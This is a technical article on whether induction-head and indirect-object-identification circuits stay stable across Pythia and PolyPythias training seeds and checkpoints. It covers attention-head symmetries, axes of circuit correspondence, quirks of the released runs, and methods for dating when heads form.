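# Stability of induction and indirect-object-identification circuits across Pythia seeds and checkpoints

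## Induction heads, indirect object identification and the meaning of stability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of parts that a person can understand. In language models, much of this work concerns circuits, which are small subgraphs of a model's components that reproduce most of the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually find a circuit in a single trained model. Training that model with another random seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the initial weights) would have led to different weights and usually to about the same accuracy, but not necessarily to the same circuit.

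Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI, lets researchers test this. Each Pythia model comes with many checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training, and the PolyPythias extension adds nine retrainings from other seeds at each of five small sizes. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence, and the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) picks the right name to end a sentence. Both mechanisms are natural test cases because researchers have already analyzed them in detail in other models.

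A safety monitor or explanation based on one attention head applies only to the training run in which the head was found, unless the finding carries over to retrained models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that a circuit nobody has checked across retrainings may be an accident of one run. In their GPT-2-style models, middle-layer heads were the hardest to match between retrainings.

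### What an attention head does

Pythia and GPT-2 are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at every position. For each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

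Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of a head into two operations. One settles where information comes from. At each position the head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at that position and every earlier one, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. These weights make up the head's attention pattern, A. The other operation settles what moves: the head multiplies the vector at the source by two matrices, V and O, and adds the product to the residual stream at the destination. If x(j) is the vector at position j, the head's output at position i is

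Σⱼ A(i, j) · O V x(j)

A head can therefore have exactly the expected attention pattern and still write an irrelevant output. This is a problem because attention patterns are much easier to measure than how later layers use a head's output.

### Induction on one sequence

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next token is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate a circuit of two attention heads in different layers.

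The circuit starts at the word "sat", where a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it, "cat", and writes information about that token into the residual stream at "sat". The head does the same at the other words, so each position now carries information about the token before it.

In a later layer, the induction head operates at the second "cat". Its query encodes "cat", and its keys encode the information that the previous-token head wrote at each position about the token before it. The query best matches the key at "sat", because the token before "sat" was "cat". The induction head attends to that position, and its V and O matrices copy the token there, which raises the logit of "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the same two steps raise the logit of "on", then "the", so the circuit can repeat a whole passage.

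Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as keys shifted back by one token. The shift needs a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model has no induction heads. They also note that a model can build induction another way, by working on positions directly, if its residual stream contains position embeddings (vectors that encode each token's place in the text). GPT-2 has such embeddings. Pythia cannot use this route because its rotary attention keeps position out of the residual stream.

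The 2021 work did not define induction heads precisely. Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token A recurs, the head attends to the token B that followed A the first time (prefix matching) and raises the logit of B (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot do well by attending to words that plausibly come next in English. Heads meet both conditions to varying degrees, so counting induction heads requires choosing a threshold.

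### The IOI task and its circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit that performs an ordinary language task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

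They measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure can solve the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

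Wang and colleagues found the heads that carry this out by working backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the signal along one path, from a chosen head to a chosen later component, with the signal that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that path had carried information the task needs. They first identified the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on back to the early layers.

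The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads. On the John and Mary prompt it works as follows.

Previous-token heads at "and", the token after the first "John", write that "John" came just before. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads at the second "John" match the information that the previous-token heads wrote and attend to "and". The circuit uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John" and a sign that the name has occurred twice, rather than to promote "and" as the next word, as the textbook account would predict.

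At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it into the residual stream, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads. Name-mover heads attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. The S-inhibition signal reduces their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit for "Mary".

Negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary", but they write in the opposite direction from the regular name-movers and lower the token's logit. Later work calls such heads copy-suppression heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. The remaining family, the backup name-movers, contributes little until the regular name-movers are removed.

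Heads are labeled by layer and then by index within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 8.10 is head 10 of layer 8.

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Attention to the preceding token on random sequences |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attention to an earlier copy of the same token |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens |
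| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Patching their route to the name-movers moves attention back to the subject |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Direct positive effect on the logits; copies names more than 95% of the time |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Direct negative effect; writes against the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Direct effect that grows after ablation of the name-movers |

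Some of these assignments are less certain than others. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because head 0.10 does not show up in the duplicate-token test on random sequences, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend only diffusely to the expected position. In a comparison of seeds, a small change in a threshold could reclassify such borderline heads and look like a change of circuit.

The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid ("John") or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in signals from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when they scrambled the name but kept the position, and to −0.99 when they kept the name but reversed the position, so that the model gave "John" the higher score. Position therefore matters more than the name. A retrained model could rely more on the name and still give the same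 answers, in which case measuring its accuracy would not detect the change.

The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by its average. Replacing or removing a component's output is called ablation. The most awkward finding for this account is that ablating all three name-movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps between the two of up to 87% of the original logit difference. Their analysis leaves out the MLPs, although ablating all of them after the first layer makes the model fail the task.

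So the GPT-2 small circuit is a strong but partial description, and we shouldn't expect a second run to match it more closely than GPT-2 small itself does. An early look at GPT-2 medium had also given reason for caution, because a few heads again drove the logits directly but some of them did not attend to either name. Researchers later looked for a version of the circuit in Pythia.

### Why "head 8.10 in both runs" is the wrong test

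If we retrained GPT-2 small from a new seed and found that head 8.10 no longer does S-inhibition, we would learn almost nothing, because the 10 in 8.10 is an arbitrary index within the layer.

A layer's attention heads work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. Reordering the heads therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input, as long as each head's query, key, value and output matrices move together (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which can be ordered in 12! ways, or about 479 million. Across its 12 layers, that gives more than 10¹⁰⁴ arrangements of the weights that all compute the same function.

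Training gives no reason to favour one arrangement either, since in the standard design every head in a layer starts with weights drawn from the same random distribution. GPT-2 small has two S-inhibition heads in layer 8, one of which is head 10. If a retrained copy also had two in that layer, head 10 would have a 2 in 12 chance of being one of them. A comparison by index would then have a 5 in 6 chance of reporting that head 10 had lost its role, even with the circuit perfectly preserved.

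Layers, unlike heads within a layer, cannot be reordered without changing the function the model computes, because later layers use the output of earlier ones. A claim such as "S-inhibition heads sit in layers 7 and 8" can therefore be tested on another training run.

Comparing the weights of two heads directly has a similar problem, because heads with quite different weights may compute the same function. Li and Shen show that a head's attention pattern stays the same if you multiply its query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in its key matrix. The value and output matrices can be changed together in a similar way without affecting the head's output. Rotary attention restricts which matrices work for queries and keys.

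A difference between runs in the number of heads that fill a role is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism, because one head's work can be split among several. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a head equals the sum of two heads with the same attention pattern, one writing a share α of its output and the other the remaining 1 − α. Three name-movers in one run could therefore do the same work as five in another. A model has a fixed number of heads, so a duplicate takes up room that another function could have used, but this does not rule out duplication.

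Runs can be compared only on properties that these rearrangements cannot alter. These include attention patterns, because the tokens of a prompt are the same in every run, as well as effects on the logits and the consequences of an ablation. The roles in the IOI circuit are defined by this sort of evidence, so researchers can look for them in other models.

### Five meanings of "the same circuit"

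Even setting indices aside, "the circuit is stable" can mean several things. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) separates them by proposing five "axes of correspondence". He borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, timing and connections even though no two brains match cell for cell. The claims in the right-hand column below are illustrations, and each could be true or false.

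| Axis | What one compares | A claim to test |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether components pass the same test of function | In every seed, some heads show both prefix matching and copying |
| Developmental | When in training they appear | In every seed of one size, the first induction head appears within the same 500 steps |
| Positional | Which layer or relative depth they occupy | In every seed, the S-inhibition heads lie just past the middle of the model |
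| Relational | Which other components they interact with | In every seed, the S-inhibition heads take their signal from induction heads |
| Configurational | Which region of weight space or activation space they occupy | Once two runs' weights are aligned, their induction heads lie close together |

Trott regards function as the minimum, and probably the only axis strictly needed, for calling two circuits the same. He argues that the other four are still useful because circuits with the same function may differ in timing or layout, these differences are worth explaining, and agreement on several axes makes it more credible that the function really is shared. This seems right, and the IOI circuit provides a concrete example because it has two sources for the position of the repeated name, duplicate-token heads and induction heads. One seed might rely more on duplicate-token heads and another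 on induction heads, with the same logit difference in both. The circuit as a whole would then appear perfectly stable on the functional axis, and only the relational axis would show the change.

The simplest heads can also be more stable on one axis than on another. Trott tested two of these axes on previous-token heads in Pythia and found that seeds agreed much more closely on timing than on position.

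A claim about a head's function also needs a test of that function. Trott cautions that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a head's role. Heads in two seeds may both attend to the right place but write different outputs.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott reads earlier work as showing that induction heads do well on every axis except the configurational one. In his account, they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and by definition they depend on a previous-token head. Much of this evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues' comparisons of models that differ in size and training data, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed. Trott writes that he knows of no study that has examined the configurational axis for induction heads.

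That gap is understandable given the symmetries above. The raw distance between two runs in weight space means little until the runs are aligned. Li and Shen aligned whole networks and found that the loss barely rose along a straight line between two independently trained language models of 160 million parameters. Their experiments include Pythia models. But this result concerns the networks' overall performance and doesn't show whether any particular head in one run has a counterpart in the other.

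### Stability over training and stability over seeds

"Stable" is also ambiguous on each of the five axes. It can mean that a circuit persists from checkpoint to checkpoint within one run, or that it recurs from run to run.

Within a run, a head index refers to the same head at every checkpoint, because training adjusts the same matrices step by step. We can therefore ask whether head 8.10, for example, has kept its role from one checkpoint to the next. It may lose the role while another head takes it up. The algorithm can then survive even though different heads carry it out, so one has to say whether "stable" refers to the individual heads or to the roles.

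Heads have no such continuity between seeds. Two runs share an architecture and training text, but anyone comparing their heads has to match them by function.

Neither kind of stability implies the other. Each seed might settle early on a fixed set of heads and keep it to the end of training, but divide the work among heads differently from other seeds. Alternatively, all seeds might develop induction heads at the same step, after which the heads keep changing roles for the rest of training. Following one run closely is not enough to distinguish these cases, and neither is comparing many runs only at their final checkpoint.

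Measuring stability takes a grid of seeds and checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, includes such a grid. Its main analyses follow one run each of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, and an appendix repeats the work on nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints to see whether candidate heads arise at similar times and in similar places. This gives 1,386 saved networks, but the sample size for any claim about seeds is nine, because all checkpoints of a run descend from the same random start and neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

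## Choosing the training runs and checkpoints

The checkpoints for such a grid come from Pythia and the seeds from PolyPythias. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of English text. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, about 300 billion tokens in all, and every size saw the same data in the same order. Each size has only one run on the standard Pile, so the original suite can show how a circuit changes with training and scale, but not with the seed.

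In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the nine extra runs at each of the five smallest sizes with the same code, text and training settings. Every run has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (before training), the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The 45 new runs add 6,930 checkpoints.

| Size | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Parameters outside the embeddings | Peak learning rate |
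|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1.2 million | 0.001 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 4.7 million | 0.001 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 18.9 million | 0.001 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 85.1 million | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 302.3 million | 0.0003 |

### What a new seed changes

In the main PolyPythias runs, the seed sets both the initial weights and the training batches. The training code shuffles the Pile's documents before packing them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so changing the seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

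Suppose a 3,000-token document contains the same name at its 400th and 1,000th tokens. In one run, the document starts at the beginning of a sequence, so both mentions fall in that sequence. In another, it starts 1,500 tokens into a sequence that ends after the document's first 549 tokens, so the second mention falls in the next sequence. Attention doesn't reach across sequences, so this repetition is an example of induction only in the first run. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". Over billions of tokens, these differences should nearly cancel out, adding noise between seeds rather than giving one a systematic advantage.

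If two seeds develop different circuits, the cause could be their initial weights or their training batches. EleutherAI released six extra runs to separate these effects, all with 160M parameters. The model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* describes three "data-seed" runs, which combine Pythia-160M's initial weights with new batches, and three "weight-seed" runs, which combine new initial weights with Pythia-160M's batches.

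The weight-seed runs do not have new initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the runs' first checkpoints with those of Pythia-160M. At step 0, the 50 weight arrays (out of 148) that start from random numbers differed from Pythia-160M's by about √2 times their own size, as expected of independent random draws. At step 1 they matched Pythia-160M's exactly, so something had apparently reset them. Tang and colleagues confirmed this with the embedding rows for tokens that never occur in the training text. Training only shrinks those rows, and in the final checkpoints they still point in the same direction as at step 1.

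The discarded step-0 weights affected later training only through the first gradient, which entered the running averages of past gradients that the Adam optimizer uses to compute weight updates. This small disturbance was enough for the weight-seed runs to end up about as far from Pythia-160M in weight space as the data-seed runs did.

So these runs cannot isolate the effect of the initial weights, but they can show how much a measurement varies when almost nothing about the training has changed. For example, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a period early in training when Pythia models assign a higher probability to the wrong name on the IOI task. They measured the lowest accuracy in nine 160M runs, where chance is 50%.

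| Runs | What differs from Pythia-160M | Lowest IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| weight-seed 1, 2, 3 | Only the optimizer's first gradient | 29.0%, 35.7%, 27.3% |
| data-seed 1, 2, 3 | Batches | 30.7%, 19.3%, 36.3% |
| seed 1, 3, 5 | Initial weights and batches | 30.7%, 14.7%, 25.3% |

Dahiya and Blondin mistakenly count the weight-seed runs as a change of initialization. Without those runs, their claim that the dip survives new initial weights rests on seeds 1, 3 and 5, and it still holds because all three fell well below chance. But in the first row, accuracy varied by more than eight points among runs with the same initial weights and batches, so a gap of only that size between two ordinary seeds is not evidence that their initial weights or data mattered.

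The data-seed runs share Pythia-160M's initial weights, so comparing them with Pythia-160M isolates the effect of the batches. Pairing data-seed1 with seed1 doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two runs saw the data in different orders. Tang and colleagues found this by checking which rare tokens had not yet appeared by each early checkpoint.

The released runs can therefore separate the effect of the batches but not that of the initial weights. To vary the weights alone, Tang and colleagues had to retrain Pythia-160M from new initial weights on the original data order. Retraining introduces other differences. The newer training code keeps lowering the learning rate until the last step, while the version used for PolyPythias reaches its minimum around step 115,000. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M from its original seed with the older code, on 8 GPUs instead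 of 32. In their test of how well one model passes a preference to another through training data, this copy was no closer to the original than a run with different batches. A fair comparison therefore needs a control run retrained with the same code and hardware.

### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Each training step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so a model has been trained on about 1.07 billion tokens by step 512, 2.10 billion by step 1,000, 4.19 billion by step 2,000 and 6.29 billion by step 3,000.

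Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear at 2.5 billion tokens. A head that forms between 2 and 5 billion tokens would form between roughly steps 954 and 2,384, and the only checkpoints in that range are steps 1,000 and 2,000. Of these, only step 2,000 comes after 2.5 billion tokens.

If the head passes a chosen threshold at step 1,050 in one run and step 1,950 in another, it first appears in both runs at the step-2,000 checkpoint. The two crossings then look simultaneous, although they are 900 steps and 1.9 billion tokens apart. Conversely, crossings at steps 990 and 1,010 look 1,000 steps apart.

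If a head's score stays above the threshold after first crossing it, the true onset lies after the last checkpoint without the head and no later than the first checkpoint with it. Two runs that both first show the head at step 2,000 could therefore have onsets up to 999 steps apart. If one run first shows it at step 1,000 and the other at step 2,000, the onsets could be between 1 and 1,487 steps apart.

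These checkpoints therefore cannot be used to show that seeds agree on an early onset to within a few hundred steps, or to rank seeds that share a recorded onset. Similarly, if a previous-token head and an induction head in a single run both first appear at step 2,000, the checkpoints cannot show which came first.

Ten seeds can also have the same recorded onset when their true onsets differ. True onsets scattered evenly between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would have a standard deviation of about 289 steps, but all ten would be recorded at step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as norms and variances, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. At 160M, the first change of state came at step 2,000 with no variation across seeds, which shows agreement only to within one checkpoint interval. They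 suggest that such early changes may be too consistent across seeds to be linked with circuit formation, but some of that consistency could come from the spacing of the checkpoints.

Their accuracy measurements are even coarser: after step 1,000, they evaluated step 3,000 and then only every 10,000th step. They conclude that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage whatever the seed. This conclusion is reasonable for a stage thousands of steps long, but it doesn't establish whether a particular head forms at the same time across seeds.

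The lowest point of a curve is even harder to place than a threshold. Dahiya and Blondin found the lowest IOI accuracy at step 2,000 in the released 160M and 410M models. If accuracy falls and recovers only once, the true minimum could be anywhere between the neighboring checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000. They also trained a separate 160M model, saving checkpoints every 50 steps, and found the minimum at step 2,850. That is within the possible range for the released 160M model, but the 850-step difference does not measure the error in that model's estimated minimum, because the separate run used a different seed and a deduplicated version of the Pile (one with repeated documents removed).

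A head can also form almost entirely between two released checkpoints. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, head 8.9 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The share of its attention on that mention rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 84.9% at step 3,000, the next released checkpoint.

When two seeds pass the threshold in the same interval, comparing their head scores at a fixed checkpoint can partly show how their progress differs. A seed whose induction head scores 0.6 at step 2,000 is further along than one whose head scores 0.2, but it may have started earlier or risen faster, and one checkpoint can't distinguish the two. The safest way to report an onset is as an interval, with the scores at both ends.

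Narrowing the interval requires new training runs with more frequent checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide one such run, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, with checkpoints every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. It cannot substitute for a released Pythia run at the stage when induction heads form, because at step 1,000 its loss differs by 0.287 from that of the released deduplicated 160M model. From step 2,000 onward, the two losses stay within 0.056 of each other.

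A multi-seed version would need fairly little compute. The first 3,000 steps are about 2% of a full run, so ten seeds would use about a fifth of the compute of one complete 160M run. Each seed should follow the learning-rate schedule of a 143,000-step run and stop early, because compressing the schedule into 3,000 steps would change the training.

### Which sizes suit which question

Induction needs only two layers, so any of the five sizes could be used to study when it forms. The smallest takes the least compute, which is how *Start Making Sense(s)* could cover nine seeds at every checkpoint. Comparing sizes also means comparing learning rates, however, because the peak learning rate at 410M is less than a third of that at 70M and below.

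A seed study of the IOI circuit needs models that can do the task, and Pythia-70M does not learn it. The 31M and 14M models have about a quarter and a sixteenth as many non-embedding parameters as 70M, so they presumably fail too. The 14M model also has only 24 heads, fewer than the 26 in the GPT-2 small circuit, although one head could fill several roles. It is an inference that these two smaller sizes fail, and that every other seed of 70M does. Measuring the mean logit difference at the final checkpoint of each run would settle both questions.

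That leaves 160M and 410M, with ten runs each, or eighteen in total without the two 410M runs that had unstable training. Pythia-160M is the better one to start with because it has the same 12 layers of 12 heads as GPT-2 small, and it also has the data-seed runs. The 410M runs can then show whether a result holds in a deeper model.

Ten runs can reveal a common difference between seeds but can easily miss a rare one. If a quarter of all possible seeds lacked S-inhibition heads, a random sample of ten would include none of those seeds about 6% of the time. Models of 1B parameters and above have no extra seeds, so they can only be used to test whether a finding holds at larger scale.

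### Other collections of retrained models

For studying when circuits first appear, the best public alternative is a set of ten GPT-2 runs from Stanford, at 124 and 355 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues count 600 checkpoints in each, almost four times as many as in a Pythia run. The smaller Stanford models also resemble the model in which Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit. Dahiya and Blondin examined two of the runs at step 1,500, for which Pythia has no checkpoint. Steps are not interchangeable between suites, so onsets should be compared in tokens. The ten runs are split between two sizes, so each size has fewer seeds than in PolyPythias.

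*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) introduced the Parc models, which comprise six seeds each of the Pythia, Mamba-1 and RWKV-4 architectures. They have 1,314 checkpoints in total, or 73 per run. Only the six Pythia runs allow a head-by-head comparison, because Mamba and RWKV do not use ordinary attention heads. These six would be a useful replication because they were trained on OpenWebText rather than the Pile, but they cannot replace PolyPythias, which has more seeds and more checkpoints per run.

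### Checking the files before measuring anything

EleutherAI hosts the models on Hugging Face, where each checkpoint is a separate branch named, for example, "step2000". A script that leaves out the branch name loads the final model, so it is worth checking that results differ between checkpoints.

The model card gives the original run's seed as 1234, but the collection page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* calls the same run "seed 0". The ten runs at each model size are the original and the ones named seed1 to seed9.

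The original models at 14M and 31M need a further check, because older comparisons between them and the nine new seeds may mix a difference in training data with a difference in seed. EleutherAI states that until February 27, 2026, the address for Pythia-14M held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile. The correct model is now there, and the old one has "deduped" in its name. Pythia Paths, an unsigned online note, reports the same mix-up at 31M and says the archived PolyPythias evaluations of both originals used the deduplicated models. The collection page supports this, since it still lists the deduplicated versions at these two sizes.

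Pythia Paths also warns that the 160M and 410M models in an older release, Pythia v0, took half as many steps with batches twice as large. Their checkpoint labels correspond to the correct token counts, but "step1000" is the 500th update.

A quick comparison of the weights at steps 0 and 1 would have revealed the problem with the weight-seed runs. The learning rate is zero at the first step, so the weights should be identical. If they differ, step 0 is not the true starting point of the run.

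After that first step, the learning rate warms up to its peak, which it reaches at around step 2,000 according to van der Wal and colleagues. The exact length of the warm-up is worth checking in the training configuration, because it overlaps with the period in which induction heads form. All ten seeds of a given model size follow the same schedule, so they might form these heads at similar times partly because their learning rates rise together. Testing this would require retraining several seeds with a longer or shorter warm-up and checking whether the time at which the heads form also changes.

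## Dating when induction heads form in each seed

Scoring every attention head at every checkpoint on a random sequence followed by an exact copy of itself shows when a run develops induction heads. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by two properties on such text, prefix matching and copying, and each property needs its own score.

### Scoring attention and copying

The prefix-matching score measures attention. For a random sequence of L tokens repeated once, let A(i, j) be the share of attention that a head at position i gives to position j. The head's score is

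1/(L − 1) · Σ A(L + i, i + 1), summed over i = 1, ..., L − 1

This score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy. If "blue", "seven", "cat" and "lamp" fill positions 1 to 4 and again 5 to 8, the first term is the attention from "blue" in position 5 to "seven" in position 2. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, averaged the score over 100 sequences, with L between 8 and 20, to get one number between 0 and 1 for each head at each checkpoint.

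The same attention matrix also gives scores for two other types of head. Averaging A(i, i − 1) identifies previous-token heads, and averaging A(L + i, i) identifies duplicate-token heads. One pass through the sequences is enough to compute all three scores.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens still scores about 0.086 when L is 8, 0.035 when L is 20 and 0.007 when L is 100. The "noise floor" that Chen and colleagues saw early in training was about 0.1. A threshold therefore means little without the sequence length, and every seed should be scored on the same sequences. Longer sequences lower the floor and make a small early rise in the score easier to see.

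Chen and colleagues measure copying by taking the dot product of the head's output at each position of a repeated sequence with the output weights of the correct next token. The result is the amount that the head adds directly to that token's logit. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, so a comparison of seeds should subtract the head's average contribution across the vocabulary. Pythia also rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so the head's output needs the same rescaling.

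A third test ablates the head by setting its output to zero. Chen and colleagues built sequences in which three random tokens A B C appear once and A B appears again after a gap, then measured how far the ablation lowered the logit of C. In Pythia-14M, this drop grew over the same steps as the prefix-matching score, and the two measures ranked several versions of the training data in the same order. This is good support for dating induction heads in this one run with the prefix-matching score, which takes less compute. In other seeds, the ablation would be worth repeating at one or two checkpoints after the score rises, in case a head attends to the right token but copies something else.

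Comparing seeds also requires one curve per run that doesn't depend on head indices. The maximum score over heads at each checkpoint shows when at least one head matches prefixes. The sum over heads measures the model's total prefix matching, but it also adds up the floor. With a floor of 0.05, the 144 heads of Pythia-160M would sum to about 7 before any of them did induction, while a single perfect head scores 1. The sum should therefore exclude the floor.

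### Turning a curve into an onset

An onset rule turns each curve into a date. The following scores are invented, and they show how much can depend on the rule.

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A (invented) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Seed B (invented) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

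| Threshold | Onset in seed A | Onset in seed B | Earlier seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | A |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 3,000 | 2,000 | B |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 3,000 | B |

Seed A's score starts rising sooner but rises more slowly, so its induction head forms first under a low threshold and second under a high one. Both orderings are valid, because the low threshold marks when the rise starts and the high threshold marks when the head is nearly formed. Chen and colleagues use both to define a formation window, which runs from when the score first rises above its floor to when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5.

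Trott dates formation by the slope of the score instead of its level. He divides the change in score between neighbouring checkpoints by the change in the logarithm of the training step, and takes the first step at which this slope exceeds a threshold. He then averages that step over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. For the invented seeds, with base-10 logarithms and flat scores before step 256, this gives about step 1,050 for A and step 1,680 for B. Averaging removes the need to defend one threshold, but neither result falls on a checkpoint. The results look precise because they are averages over thresholds, and they don't narrow the interval in which each head formed.

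The safest way to date when induction heads form is to fix a low and a high threshold before looking at the seeds, and to count a crossing only if the score is still above that threshold at the next checkpoint. When Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-14M to step 3,000, its induction score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000 and then fluctuated, so a single reading near a high threshold could fall on either side of it.

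### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

The broadest evidence on timing across seeds comes from Trott's experiment on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He examined nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) on sentences from the Natural Stories Corpus, a set of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

1/(n − 1) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, ..., n

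Trott took the highest score of any head at each checkpoint. In all four model sizes, this maximum began to climb around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. He fitted a single smooth curve to all 36 runs, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input. The curve accounted for 95% of the variance, with the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two runs of different sizes.

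Larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott also measured the 14M seeds on each of the ten stories separately, and every seed began to change around step 1,000 on every story. The choice of text is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement.

These numbers are weaker evidence about onsets than they seem. Trott used 16 checkpoints, but his list repeats step 1,000, so it identifies only 15: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and steps 1,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. If the missing checkpoint is step 2,000, he measured both ends of the reported onset range, but if it is a later step, the upper limit of 2,000 comes from the fitted curve.

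Curves that start flat, rise once and stay high also tend to correlate strongly, even when their onsets differ. For example, two hypothetical seeds might both score 0.10 at the eleven checkpoints up to step 512 and 0.80 at the last three. At step 1,000 one scores 0.35 and the other 0.20, and at step 2,000 they score 0.75 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.3, the first seed has its onset at step 1,000 and the second at step 2,000, but their trajectories still correlate at 0.99. Correlation also ignores differences in height, so a seed that peaks at 0.4 can correlate perfectly with one that peaks at 0.8. The R² is similarly insensitive to onset timing, because most of the variance lies between the flat start and the high end.

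The finding that seeds start to rise in the same early stretch of training still holds despite these objections, though closer agreement in timing remains unproven. If one of the 36 runs had developed its first previous-token head at step 20,000, the delay would have been obvious.

The difference between sizes may also come from the number of heads. The maximum covers 24 heads in 14M and 384 in 410M, and the highest of 384 scores would tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the individual heads behaved alike. This could make larger models appear to start forming induction heads earlier and reach higher peak scores. It does not affect comparisons between seeds of the same size, which have the same number of heads.

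Trott found that where the heads form was less consistent. In 14M, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only a weak tendency for them to appear in the middle layers. He also measured the ratio of a head's attention on the previous token to its attention on the current one, which gave much the same results for timing but different results for position. The timing claim is therefore better supported than the position claim.

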